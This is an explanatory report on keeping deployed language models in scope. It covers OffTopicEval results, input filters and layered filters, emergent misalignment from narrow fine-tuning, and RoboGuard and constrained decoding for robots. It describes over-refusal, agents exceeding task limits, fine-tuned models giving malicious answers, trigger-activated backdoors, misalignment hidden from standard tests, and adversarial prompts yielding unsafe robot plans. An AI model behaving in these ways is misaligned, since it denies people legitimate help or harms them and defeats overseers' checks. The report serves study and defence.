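Most of the differences among the top-scoring models come from the disguised requests. The table also shows why a buyer should not rely on the final score alone. Mistral 24B scores higher than Qwen-3 235B, but it refuses more than a quarter of the questions it should answer, and about half of them in Hindi.

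A good result for a company's flagship model is weak evidence of how its cheaper models will perform. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain irrelevant questions but refused most of the disguised ones, so a model that refuses one kind of request may not refuse the other. The elaborate wording of the disguised questions may have made them look suspicious, while a bare geography question looked harmless.

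Results also vary with the assistant. As the human-resources helper, Llama-3.3 70B refused 69% of disguised requests, compared with an average of 4% across all 21 assistants. Once it had answered one such request, its refusal rate on later ones fell to 3%. An organisation should therefore test its own assistant with its own system prompt, and has some reason to start a fresh conversation for each task.

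Lei and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, makes models more likely to accept irrelevant requests. Reasoning made several Qwen-3 models much worse, but the 30B reasoning version scored 89, the best of any open model in the study, and the 4B version also improved. These were the only two sizes at which the study tested a separately released reasoning model, so how a company trains a model may matter more than whether it reasons.

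They also argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and treat this as a proxy for more serious failures. That goes too far, because nobody has shown that a bank helper that breaks its instructions by naming the capital of Peru is more likely to give dangerous financial advice. The result is still useful as evidence about the instructions. If a system prompt cannot reliably exclude trivia, an organisation should not rely on it alone to exclude anything that matters.

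### Reminding the model of its job

The researchers tried two remedies that add a short text after the user's request and leave the model unchanged. Query grounding tells the model to restate the request in its simplest form and then decide whether to respond. System-prompt grounding tells it to set aside the preceding text, return to the system prompt and then decide. The table gives the English scores, with the share of valid requests accepted in brackets.

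| Model | No reminder | Query grounding | System-prompt grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 54 (100%) | 77 (91%) | 95 (98%) |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65 (85%) | 83 (89%) | 92 (86%) |
| GPT-5 | 89 (99%) | 92 (98%) | 92 (98%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 (97%) | 84 (82%) | 71 (57%) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 64 (74%) | 58 (93%) | 51 (37%) |

Adding just a couple of sentences gave Llama a remarkable 41-point gain, but the same sentences made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of valid requests. With system-prompt grounding, Mistral 24B accepted only 19% of valid requests in Hindi. Both reminders also make the model decide yes or no before it answers, and that step alone may account for some of the gain.

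A longer system prompt involves a similar trade-off. When the researchers gave Mistral 24B only the first paragraph of each prompt, it accepted 91% of valid requests and refused 7% of disguised ones. With the full prompt, it accepted 72% and refused 77%. Training the limit into the model can increase wrongful refusals even more. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes refusal training that raised them from 2% to 74% on one test.

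### Whether newer models do better

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of OffTopicEval on models from 2026. In related tests, current models seem to follow a single clear rule quite well but still struggle when a request involves several rules.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as chatbots for 30 invented companies. In one example, the company's rules allow the chatbot to describe products but forbid personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks about lunch. The right reply describes the food and leaves out the advice. Five of the models had error rates of 2% to 4% when tested on one rule at a time, and 16% to 49% when a request required them to apply several of those rules together.

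For seven of the nine models, the hardest cases were ones where the chatbot had to establish something before releasing information. Many safety rules have this form. For example, a maintenance assistant might have to confirm that an ejection seat's safety pins are in place before giving the steps for removing the seat.

The average error rate over all nine models was 33%, but this does not estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures. Simpler ways of writing requests from the same rules produced error rates of only 4% to 11%. However, the model that marked the answers missed about 30% of the errors that people found. Real traffic gives some support to the main finding. In 1,000 labelled exchanges with deployed chatbots, nearly half involved more than one rule, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong as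 the rest.

Agents that carry out long tasks also have difficulty staying in scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) measured how often eight models stayed within a task's stated limits while pursuing its goal, and the rates ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. Some of the most capable models did well and others did badly, so the results give no reason to expect that greater capability alone will solve the problem. The exact ranking deserves little weight because the test was a pilot with 30 tasks.

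### Filters outside the model

An input filter checks a request before the model receives it. Suppose the hypothetical air force depot adds an assistant that answers typed questions about its maintenance manuals. The simplest filter is a list of allowed topics. If the list contains "hydraulics" and "brakes", the filter may reject "fluid under the left main gear" and admit a request for a poem about brakes. A list of forbidden words is no better. It could block a question that technicians should ask, such as how to make the explosive cartridge safe before removing an ejection seat.

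A classifier can use the whole sentence as input. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes classifiers developed at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. Developers rarely have real requests before launch, so the team had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, half of them off-topic. The team then trained small classifiers on some of these pairs. Each classifier takes a system prompt and a user request and returns the probability that the request is off-topic.

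On 17,201 pairs held back for testing, the best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic requests (its recall), and 99% of the requests it flagged were off-topic (its precision). GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse off-topic requests had a recall of 97% and a precision of 94%. A simple measure of similarity between the two texts in each pair caught 42% of the off-topic requests.

These figures probably overstate the classifier's performance. Results were similar on pairs written by other language models, but recall dropped to 74% on a collection of harmful requests with local content. Precision also depends on how common off-topic requests are, and they made up half of the test requests. If only ten requests in every thousand were off-topic, a classifier with the same error rates would correctly block about ten and wrongly block about ten others, so about half of its blocks would be mistakes.

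The operator has to choose the probability at which the filter blocks. Suppose the filter's probabilities are accurate, admitting an out-of-scope request costs M, and refusing a valid one costs W. If the probability that a request is out of scope is p, blocking makes sense only when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as:

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If wrongful acceptance and wrongful refusal are equally bad, the filter should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be off-topic. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad, the threshold should rise to 90%. *OffTopicEval*'s score can't reflect this judgement because it gives acceptance and refusal equal weight.

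How strict a filter should be also depends on what it does with a flagged query. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) describes a tool that predicts which queries to a clinical system will end in a rejected answer. A strict setting, meant for withholding answers, produced only three false alarms in the test set. Looser settings, meant for showing a warning or starting an extra check, caught 94% to 99% of the bad cases but raised more false alarms. False alarms matter more when the system withholds answers, because a doctor can ignore an unnecessary warning but cannot read a withheld answer.

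A filter built for one purpose may do poorly at another. *What Can Be Enforced?*, a 2026 paper on tool-using agents, reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, caught 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of the malicious instructions in a test of agents. It wrongly blocked 9% to 10% of acceptable cases in both. Newer filters can do better on harmless requests that sound dangerous. One, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged 4% of them. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its filter wrongly blocked 1 of 238 harmless requests, while a comparison filter blocked 85. The sample is small enough that the new filter's true rate could easily be 2%.

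### Two filters in series

Every filter misses some out-of-scope requests, so an obvious response is to add a second filter. Suppose a large service receives 10,000 out-of-scope requests a day, one filter misses 5% of them, the other misses 4%, and either can block a request. If the filters' errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of these requests, or 20 a day.

The guarantee is much weaker without the assumption of independence. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, sets out the general bounds. A request passes both filters only if each one misses it, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lower of the two individual rates. Here that limit is 4%, or 400 requests a day. The joint rate reaches it if the first filter misses everything that the second one misses. Using both filters is then slightly better than using the first alone, but no better than using the second alone.

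The real figure will usually lie somewhere between 20 and 400, and for two filters it depends on the correlation ρ between their misses. If the miss rates are a and b, the joint rate is:

ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With rates of 5% and 4%, the square root is about 0.043. A correlation of 0.1 therefore raises the joint rate from 0.2% to about 0.63%, or 63 requests a day. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 1.48%, or 148 requests a day.

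Eslamimehr also considers errors with a common cause. Two filters may come from the same base model or have learned from the same examples, so that unfamiliar shorthand defeats both. Let γ be the largest share of out-of-scope requests affected by such a cause, and assume that in the worst case both filters miss all of them. If the errors on the remaining requests are independent, the joint miss rate is at most:

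γ + (1 − γ) × ab

Here a and b are the miss rates when the common cause is absent. If γ is 1%, the bound is about 1.2%, or 120 requests a day. If the operator then cuts a and b tenfold, to 0.5% and 0.4%, the bound falls only to about 100 a day, because nearly all of it comes from the common cause. A third filter with the same weakness would not help either. To guarantee fewer than 100, the operator has to reduce γ, for instance by choosing filters with different suppliers, training data or methods.

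The bounds do not give the value of γ or ρ. Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that no feasible test can establish independence concerned failure rates of one in 10,000. At rates of 5% and 4%, an operator can learn a good deal by running both filters on the same requests. Of 1,000 out-of-scope requests, about two would pass both filters if their errors were independent, and about 40 would in the worst case. As with other tests, the result holds only for requests like those in the sample.

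A second filter also adds wrongful refusals. If each filter wrongly blocks 3% of valid requests and the errors are independent, together they block 5.9%. Overlapping errors lower the total, to 3% if both filters make exactly the same mistakes. *CivicShield* (2026) estimates that a seven-layer defence for a government chatbot would wrongly block 7.8% of queries if each layer could block alone, and calls this unacceptable for a public service. The figure is modelled rather than measured. The paper proposes adding up the layers' suspicion scores and blocking only when the total is high.

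When both filters must agree before a request is blocked, wrongful refusals fall from 5.9% to 0.09% if the filters make these errors independently, but the share of out-of-scope requests that get through rises to 8.8%, more than either filter would miss alone. An operator can reduce both error rates at once only with better filters or better information about the request.

### When a refusal does harm

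When people depend on a system for safety information, a wrongful refusal is unsafe because it withholds that information when somebody needs it. Treating refusal as the safe error is reasonable for a bank's assistant, because the customer can ring the bank instead. Safety engineers already ask what happens if an output is missing, and a wrongful refusal is one way that can happen.

Suppose hydraulic fluid sprays into a technician's eyes at the depot. A colleague types "fluid in eyes what do i do" into the manual assistant. The manuals contain the first-aid instructions, so the request is valid, but a filter could easily classify it as a medical question and block it. The colleague would then lose time rewording the question or searching for the right page, and the injury may get worse.

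Wrongful refusals may also be more common in emergencies than average error rates suggest. People in a hurry write short, misspelled messages about fire, blood or poison, which look less like the ordinary requests developers use to tune a filter. This is an inference, since the error rates above do not come from real emergencies. *OffTopicEval*'s valid requests, for example, are tidy multiple-choice questions. A filter with a low average error rate could still fail in emergencies. If it wrongly blocked 1% of 10,000 valid requests, those 100 could include all 50 urgent ones.

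Some tests now count needless refusal as a failure. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there is a clear, safe way to do the task. This rule affected 233 of 9,308 runs. Eslamimehr's comparison of GPT, Claude and Gemini models supports this approach. Harmful compliance was low, and the models differed mainly in how useful they were on harmless requests and how well they directed people to a safe alternative. Automated judges scored fewer than half of the responses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

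The case against relaxing a filter for emergencies is that anyone can claim to have one. A filter that admits every request containing the word "urgent" would soon admit almost anything. It is better to have more options than answering or refusing. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) adds a third, in which an agent asks a person before acting, with an adjustable threshold for when to ask. This works only if someone can reply in time, which is least certain on a night shift.

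The bank helper's fixed reply only lists the subjects it covers, but the depot's filter could show the emergency number, the duty engineer's extension and a link to the first-aid pages every time it blocks a request. This would do no harm when the request was for a poem. The first-aid pages should also be on a poster by the hydraulic bench, where no filter can block them.

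## What happens when a model is narrowed by further training

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on examples from one field, changes the model itself, which a system prompt does not do. A model fine-tuned on aircraft maintenance will usually still respond to requests on other subjects, because fine-tuning adds skill in a field without removing much outside it. When it does remove something, it is often the tendency to refuse harmful requests. In some experiments, narrow training on bad examples also led models to give harmful answers on subjects the examples didn't cover.

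### Defense Llama

In November 2024 the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 for planning military and intelligence operations. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy.

Scale AI wanted Defense Llama to answer more questions about warfare than ordinary models do. Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that ordinary models refused officers' questions on the subject or told them to seek a diplomatic solution. In a demonstration, Defense Llama discussed which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian building, while a commercial model declined the question as out of scope. A military planner may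 legitimately need that answer, but fine-tuning removed a bound in this case.

The limits on Defense Llama come from restricted access. It runs only on Scale AI's Donovan platform, in controlled government environments, which restricts who can use it but does little to restrict what they ask. Scale AI's announcement gives no results from tests on non-military subjects.

Specialised models for maintenance are also plausible. Fortune (2024) reported that Oracle was adapting Llama to synthesise aircraft maintenance documents, which is close to what the hypothetical depot's assistant does.

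### What fine-tuning adds and what it takes away

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies requests paired with example answers. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives to token k of the example answer, given all the text before it. Suppose the next word in an example is "inspected" and the model gives it a probability of 24%. With natural logarithms, that word adds 1.43 to the loss. Raising its probability to 90% cuts this to 0.11. The sum covers only the example answers, so becoming worse at poetry or chemistry does not in itself lower the loss.

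Many developers use a method called LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32, a common size in the experiments below, has about 1.6% as many numbers as the matrix. The original weights still hold everything the model had learned, but the adapter can change how much of it appears in the output.

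Models can still lose abilities by accident, and refusals seem especially easy to lose. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless data such as school mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions substantially weakened refusals in a small Llama 3.1 model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage. Maintenance manuals are full of numbered lists, so the depot could not assume that training on them was safe.

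Further training does not always cause this damage. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, but UltraMedical did become safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

### The insecure-code experiment

Weakened refusals matter only when a user asks for something harmful, but Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe models that gave harmful answers to innocent questions. They first released the work in February 2025, and *Nature* published an extended version in January 2026.

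The training set had 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. Every answer contained only code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the answer mentioned security. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but also lets anyone on the system change the copy.

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this set, and it then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. They asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, used another copy of GPT-4o to score each answer for harm, and discarded incoherent ones.

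The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, in this case malicious or harmful ones, 20% of the time. The original model never did. One answer suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and another said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. (It concerns a single model, unlike emergent behaviour among several agents.)

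The 20% figure depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because those questions showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A 6% rate would still be alarming in a maintenance assistant, but Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict harm in practical use.

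### What the controls rule out

When the researchers fine-tuned models on secure answers to the same programming requests, the models did not become broadly misaligned. Neither fine-tuning itself nor training on a large amount of Python therefore explains the effect.

The researchers also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models typically refused explicit harmful requests but gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. A loss of refusals therefore cannot explain the broad misalignment, and a test of refusals alone could miss it. This comparison is mildly reassuring about Defense Llama, because Scale AI also trained it to refuse less, though on very different data.

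In another control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users openly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The model again did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters, since it is helping a teacher who asks for insecure code but sabotaging a user who doesn't know about the flaw.

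This control ruled out less than it first seemed to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with questions surrounded by text about preparing a class and having legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on the openly requested insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with that text and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. For GPT-4o the corresponding rate was only 0.3%, so a stated purpose in the training data may prevent the problem in one model but only confine it to certain prompts in another.

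Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. These models gave normal answers without the trigger, so general damage to them cannot explain the behaviour. The result is worrying for buyers because an attacker who tampered with the training data could choose a trigger that no tester would think to try.

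The effect does not depend on code. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained fresh copies on the sequences without that instruction. Misalignment appeared again, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Misalignment also appeared in a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, so a company's safety training cannot be the only cause.

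### Two explanations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after bad fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened the top-ranked ones. They named one feature the "toxic persona" because it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

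They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that making a malicious character more likely is an easy way to reduce the loss on bad examples. The character's other habits then come with it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

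*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the persona account. It reports that fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data in the base model's internal representation. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. The paper also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over between models.

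Both accounts may be partly right, since a feature can cause harmful answers while distance determines which questions activate it. The distance result is more useful to a tester because it helps them choose which questions to try first.

### Which models it affects

Betley and colleagues cite experiments that found the effect even in small models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, some of which a depot could run on its own computers. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became consistently misaligned, both with more than 200 billion parameters. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 did.

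Larger models were more susceptible in that study, but Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size across eight models and 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after, their measure is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred:

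Δ = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 60%, for example, gives 0.2. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes are hard to interpret because Ministral also lost general ability, which can look like misbehaviour, and the LoRA adapter may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual architecture.

### Remedies that can hide the problem

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. They saved copies of each model as it learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming measurably misaligned. Stopping early never worked for the medical advice, where misalignment appeared much sooner. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) got its best results by mixing carefully selected safety examples into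 the training data.

A model misaligned by further training can look easy to repair. Wang and colleagues cut the misalignment of an insecure-code model to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw a Qwen model recover after 40 examples, and further bad training did not undo the recovery. But the good answers they used were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the repaired model misaligned again.

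More seriously, Dubiński and colleagues found that a repaired model can pass the standard test and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its bad training data. They asked each model the same eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good answers | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
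| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with good answers | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good answers | near 0% | 0.41% |

Ordinary subject matter can have the same effect as a format. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which the 20% containing fish were poisonous. Afterward, 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip.

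They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks expected. It reduced misalignment on the standard test, but innocuous system prompts, such as one asking for a direct, honest assistant, could bring it back. These remedies are still worth using because they often reduce harmful answers even in the contexts that trigger them, but a clean test result afterwards isn't good evidence that the problem has gone.

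### Whether the training data were too unusual

One objection is that no sensible organisation would knowingly train its assistant on thousands of sabotaged answers. Follow-up studies largely support this objection where the training data are good. Wang and colleagues found no emergent misalignment after training on correct advice, and Domingues and colleagues found almost none in models trained on good answers to the same requests.

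Wang and colleagues produced the effect with data as mundane as incorrect advice on health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones and are also harder to remove. Misalignment appeared on the researchers' test only when at least a quarter of the answers in the health data were wrong, and at least three quarters in the code data. But Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment with only 5% insecure code when they used the Python format.

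A real maintenance archive also contains mistakes, but most are presumably honest. The bad advice in these experiments came from a model that researchers had told to be wrong, and it is unclear whether honest mistakes have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had already been slightly misaligned.

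Nobody appears to have published a test of emergent misalignment on military training data. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a defence ministry that trains a model to refuse less, but only as a hypothetical. For a model like Defense Llama, weakened refusals are the better-established danger, but its developer should also check for emergent misalignment.

### Testing outside the task

The insecure-code experiment shows why a developer who fine-tunes a model for one task should test it on more than that task. If the depot fine-tuned its assistant on old logs, it should also test the assistant with harmful requests and with ordinary questions about other subjects. It should repeat both sets of tests in the format of a log entry, where the effects of bad training data would be most likely to appear. Running the same tests on the original model would show which faults the fine-tuning had introduced.

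These tests have to be fairly large. At a misalignment rate of 0.41%, the lowest in the table's last column, a tester who samples 100 answers has about a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned ones, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The questions also need to cover several kinds of misbehaviour. In Domingues and colleagues' study, models trained on one set of bad mathematics answers scored zero on the original eight questions, although the measure of deception had risen by 0.31.

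The depot would need to repeat the tests after every retraining, even if the data had barely changed. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one training run but not in another that differed only in its random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The depot's assistant receives the log entries in its prompt, so the depot does not need to retrain it just to use recent ones.

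## Checking a language model's plans before a robot carries them out

A developer who cannot be sure how a model will behave can check what it proposes without changing the model. This approach suits robots because a robot's plan is often a short list of commands from a fixed set, which ordinary software can check against a rule. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot moves. RoboGuard enforces an output bound, meaning that the model may write any plan but only approved plans take effect.

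In simulation, RoboGuard cut the rate of unsafe plans under adversarial prompts from 92.3% to 2.3% and blocked none of the safe tasks. Its weakness is that it relies on a second language model to interpret the safety rules, and no calculation can show that the interpretation is correct.

### From a general rule to a formal constraint

Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's commands and some rules in ordinary language. Ravichandran and colleagues used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

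A program cannot check a plan against "do not harm anyone", because the rule doesn't mention specific commands or places. RoboGuard therefore first works out what the rule means in the robot's current surroundings. The robot uses its camera and laser scanner to build a map of the regions it can drive to and the objects it has recognised, with links between them. A language model receives the map, the rules and the commands, reasons through the rules one by one, and writes constraints for this map. It never receives the user's request, so a user cannot persuade it to ignore a rule.

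The constraints use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Imagine that the hypothetical air force depot has an inspection robot and that a technician is working in bay 2. One constraint could be:

G(!goto(bay_2))

G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot must never go to bay 2. Another operator, F, means "at some point". The constraint G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit))) requires a robot that goes to the exit to go somewhere else later, so that it can pass through without blocking the way. But it sets no deadline, so a robot that waited in the doorway for an hour before leaving would still satisfy it.

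A constraint also covers only the commands it names. The test robot's "inspect" command makes it drive to an object and examine it. If there is a pump in bay 2, inspect(pump_2) would take the robot to the technician without breaking the first constraint. The language model has to write another constraint for that command, and the software that checks the plan cannot detect a missing constraint.

### Checking the plan

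Suppose the planning model proposes goto(corridor), goto(bay_2), inspect(pump_2). Ordinary software turns the constraints into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The constraint banning bay 2 needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". The checker starts in "kept" and reads the plan one command at a time. It stays in "kept" after goto(corridor) and moves to "broken" after goto(bay_2). No later command can return it to "kept", so the plan fails the check.

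RoboGuard sends a plan to the robot unchanged if it passes and returns the safety constraints in its place if it fails. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's preferences as far as safety allows, but the algorithm they print accepts or rejects the whole plan rather than removing only the offending step. A robot can satisfy any list of prohibitions by doing nothing, so rejecting a plan is safe only when the robot can safely stand still.

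They also prove that the checker never approves a plan that breaks the constraints. The proof does not establish that the constraints are the right ones. If the language model overlooked the technician, the checker would approve a plan to drive into bay 2 because the plan would satisfy the constraints.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) had already applied temporal logic to robots that run on language models. Ravichandran and colleagues say that existing methods typically required people to write the constraints by hand, which is impractical for a robot in unfamiliar buildings. General rules can also cover hazards that nobody listed in advance. In some of the team's tests, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

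### What the tests found

Ravichandran and colleagues used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as to enter a dangerous area or collide with a person, and ran them in three kinds of simulated environments. They then tried 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot.

| Test | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
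|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial requests, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial requests made with access to RoboGuard's internal state, simulation | not reported | 5.2% |
| Adversarial requests, real robot | 100% | 0% |

The planning model refused nearly all the plain requests but few of the adversarial ones, so the external check made the most difference where the model's training had failed. The 35 trials on the real robot without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

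The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. But most were easy, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, and gave the robot little reason to go near anything forbidden. A better test of needless refusals would include legitimate work close to people. The trial on the real robot had only ten safe tasks, too few to rule out a needless refusal rate of 25%.

Since the checker enforces whatever constraints it receives, the remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable constraints. In a separate test, Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the language model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the constraints. The rate of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5. The checker was the same each time, so worse constraints caused the entire increase.

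RoboGuard depends just as much on the robot's map. In one trial the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, the language model wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from them. If the robot had failed to detect the person, the model would not have written that constraint.

### Removing forbidden options before the model chooses

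RoboGuard checks a finished plan, whereas constrained decoding restricts the model while it is writing. Before the model produces each token, software works out which tokens the rules allow. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ, where the sum covers only the allowed tokens

A model that chooses a drone's next command might assign a probability of 0.6 to climb, 0.2 to hold, 0.1 to return and 0.1 to land. If the drone is at its maximum permitted altitude, the software sets the probability of climb to zero and divides the other three by their sum, 0.4, so hold becomes 0.5 and return and land become 0.25 each. The model then cannot choose to climb, however a user words the request, and an inspector can confirm this by reading the code.

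The output is now permitted, but it may still be wrong for the situation. Rescaling keeps the probabilities of hold, return and land in their original proportions, regardless of which is safest. If the battery is nearly empty, the drone should land, yet it will hold its position half the time. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise states that when a model writes a program, constrained decoding can guarantee that the completed program follows the grammar, but not that it does the right thing.

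*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines feasible mass as the total probability of the allowed tokens, and shows that a constraint changes the output substantially when the feasible mass is small. An operator could treat a low feasible mass as a warning. If the model puts 99% of its probability on a forbidden command, it may be better to call a person than to pick from the remaining 1%.

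When a command has several tokens, checking them one at a time can also make an unlikely command much more likely. Suppose the model starts a command with "turn" 60% of the time and "hold" 40% of the time. After "turn", it chooses "left" 95% of the time and "right" 5%, but turning left would cross a boundary. The software allows "turn", because "turn right" is still possible, and then forces the model to write "right". The drone therefore turns right 60% of the time, although the model gave that command a probability of only 3%. If the software had instead ruled out "turn left" as a complete command and rescaled the remaining probabilities, the drone would turn right about 7% of the time.

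*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that the two procedures can give different results. *GrammarRL* (2026) says the exact version is generally impractical because the software would have to account for every valid continuation. A drone with a dozen possible commands can avoid this problem by scoring each complete command.

Rules with deadlines are harder to enforce. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) describes SafeDec, which adjusts the scores of a robot's possible actions according to whether they are likely to satisfy a rule. But checking the next action may not show whether the robot can still meet a deadline several minutes away. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, use signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits. A rule could then require a robot to clear a doorway within ten seconds. Their system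 completed 80% of 49 constrained tasks safely. The other 20% may include tasks that the robot failed to complete but did nothing dangerous.

### Handing control to a simpler system

Aviation engineers have an older way to supervise a controller that is too complex to verify. The complex controller flies the aircraft, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the aircraft leaves a safe region. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software on military jets that prevents crashes into the ground. The software compares the predicted flight path with the terrain, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It responds the same way whatever the cause of the descent, so it could protect an unconscious pilot or correct a faulty AI system.

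The method depends on a safe region that instruments can measure, enough time to switch, and a fallback that is itself safe. For a drone approaching a geofence, the calculation is short:

margin = d − (v × t + v² ÷ 2a)

Here d is the distance to the fence, v is the drone's speed, t is its reaction time and a is its braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and another 40 while stopping. The simple controller must therefore take over at least 50 metres from the fence. The fallback is to hover, which is safe only while the battery lasts, so the drone must eventually land.

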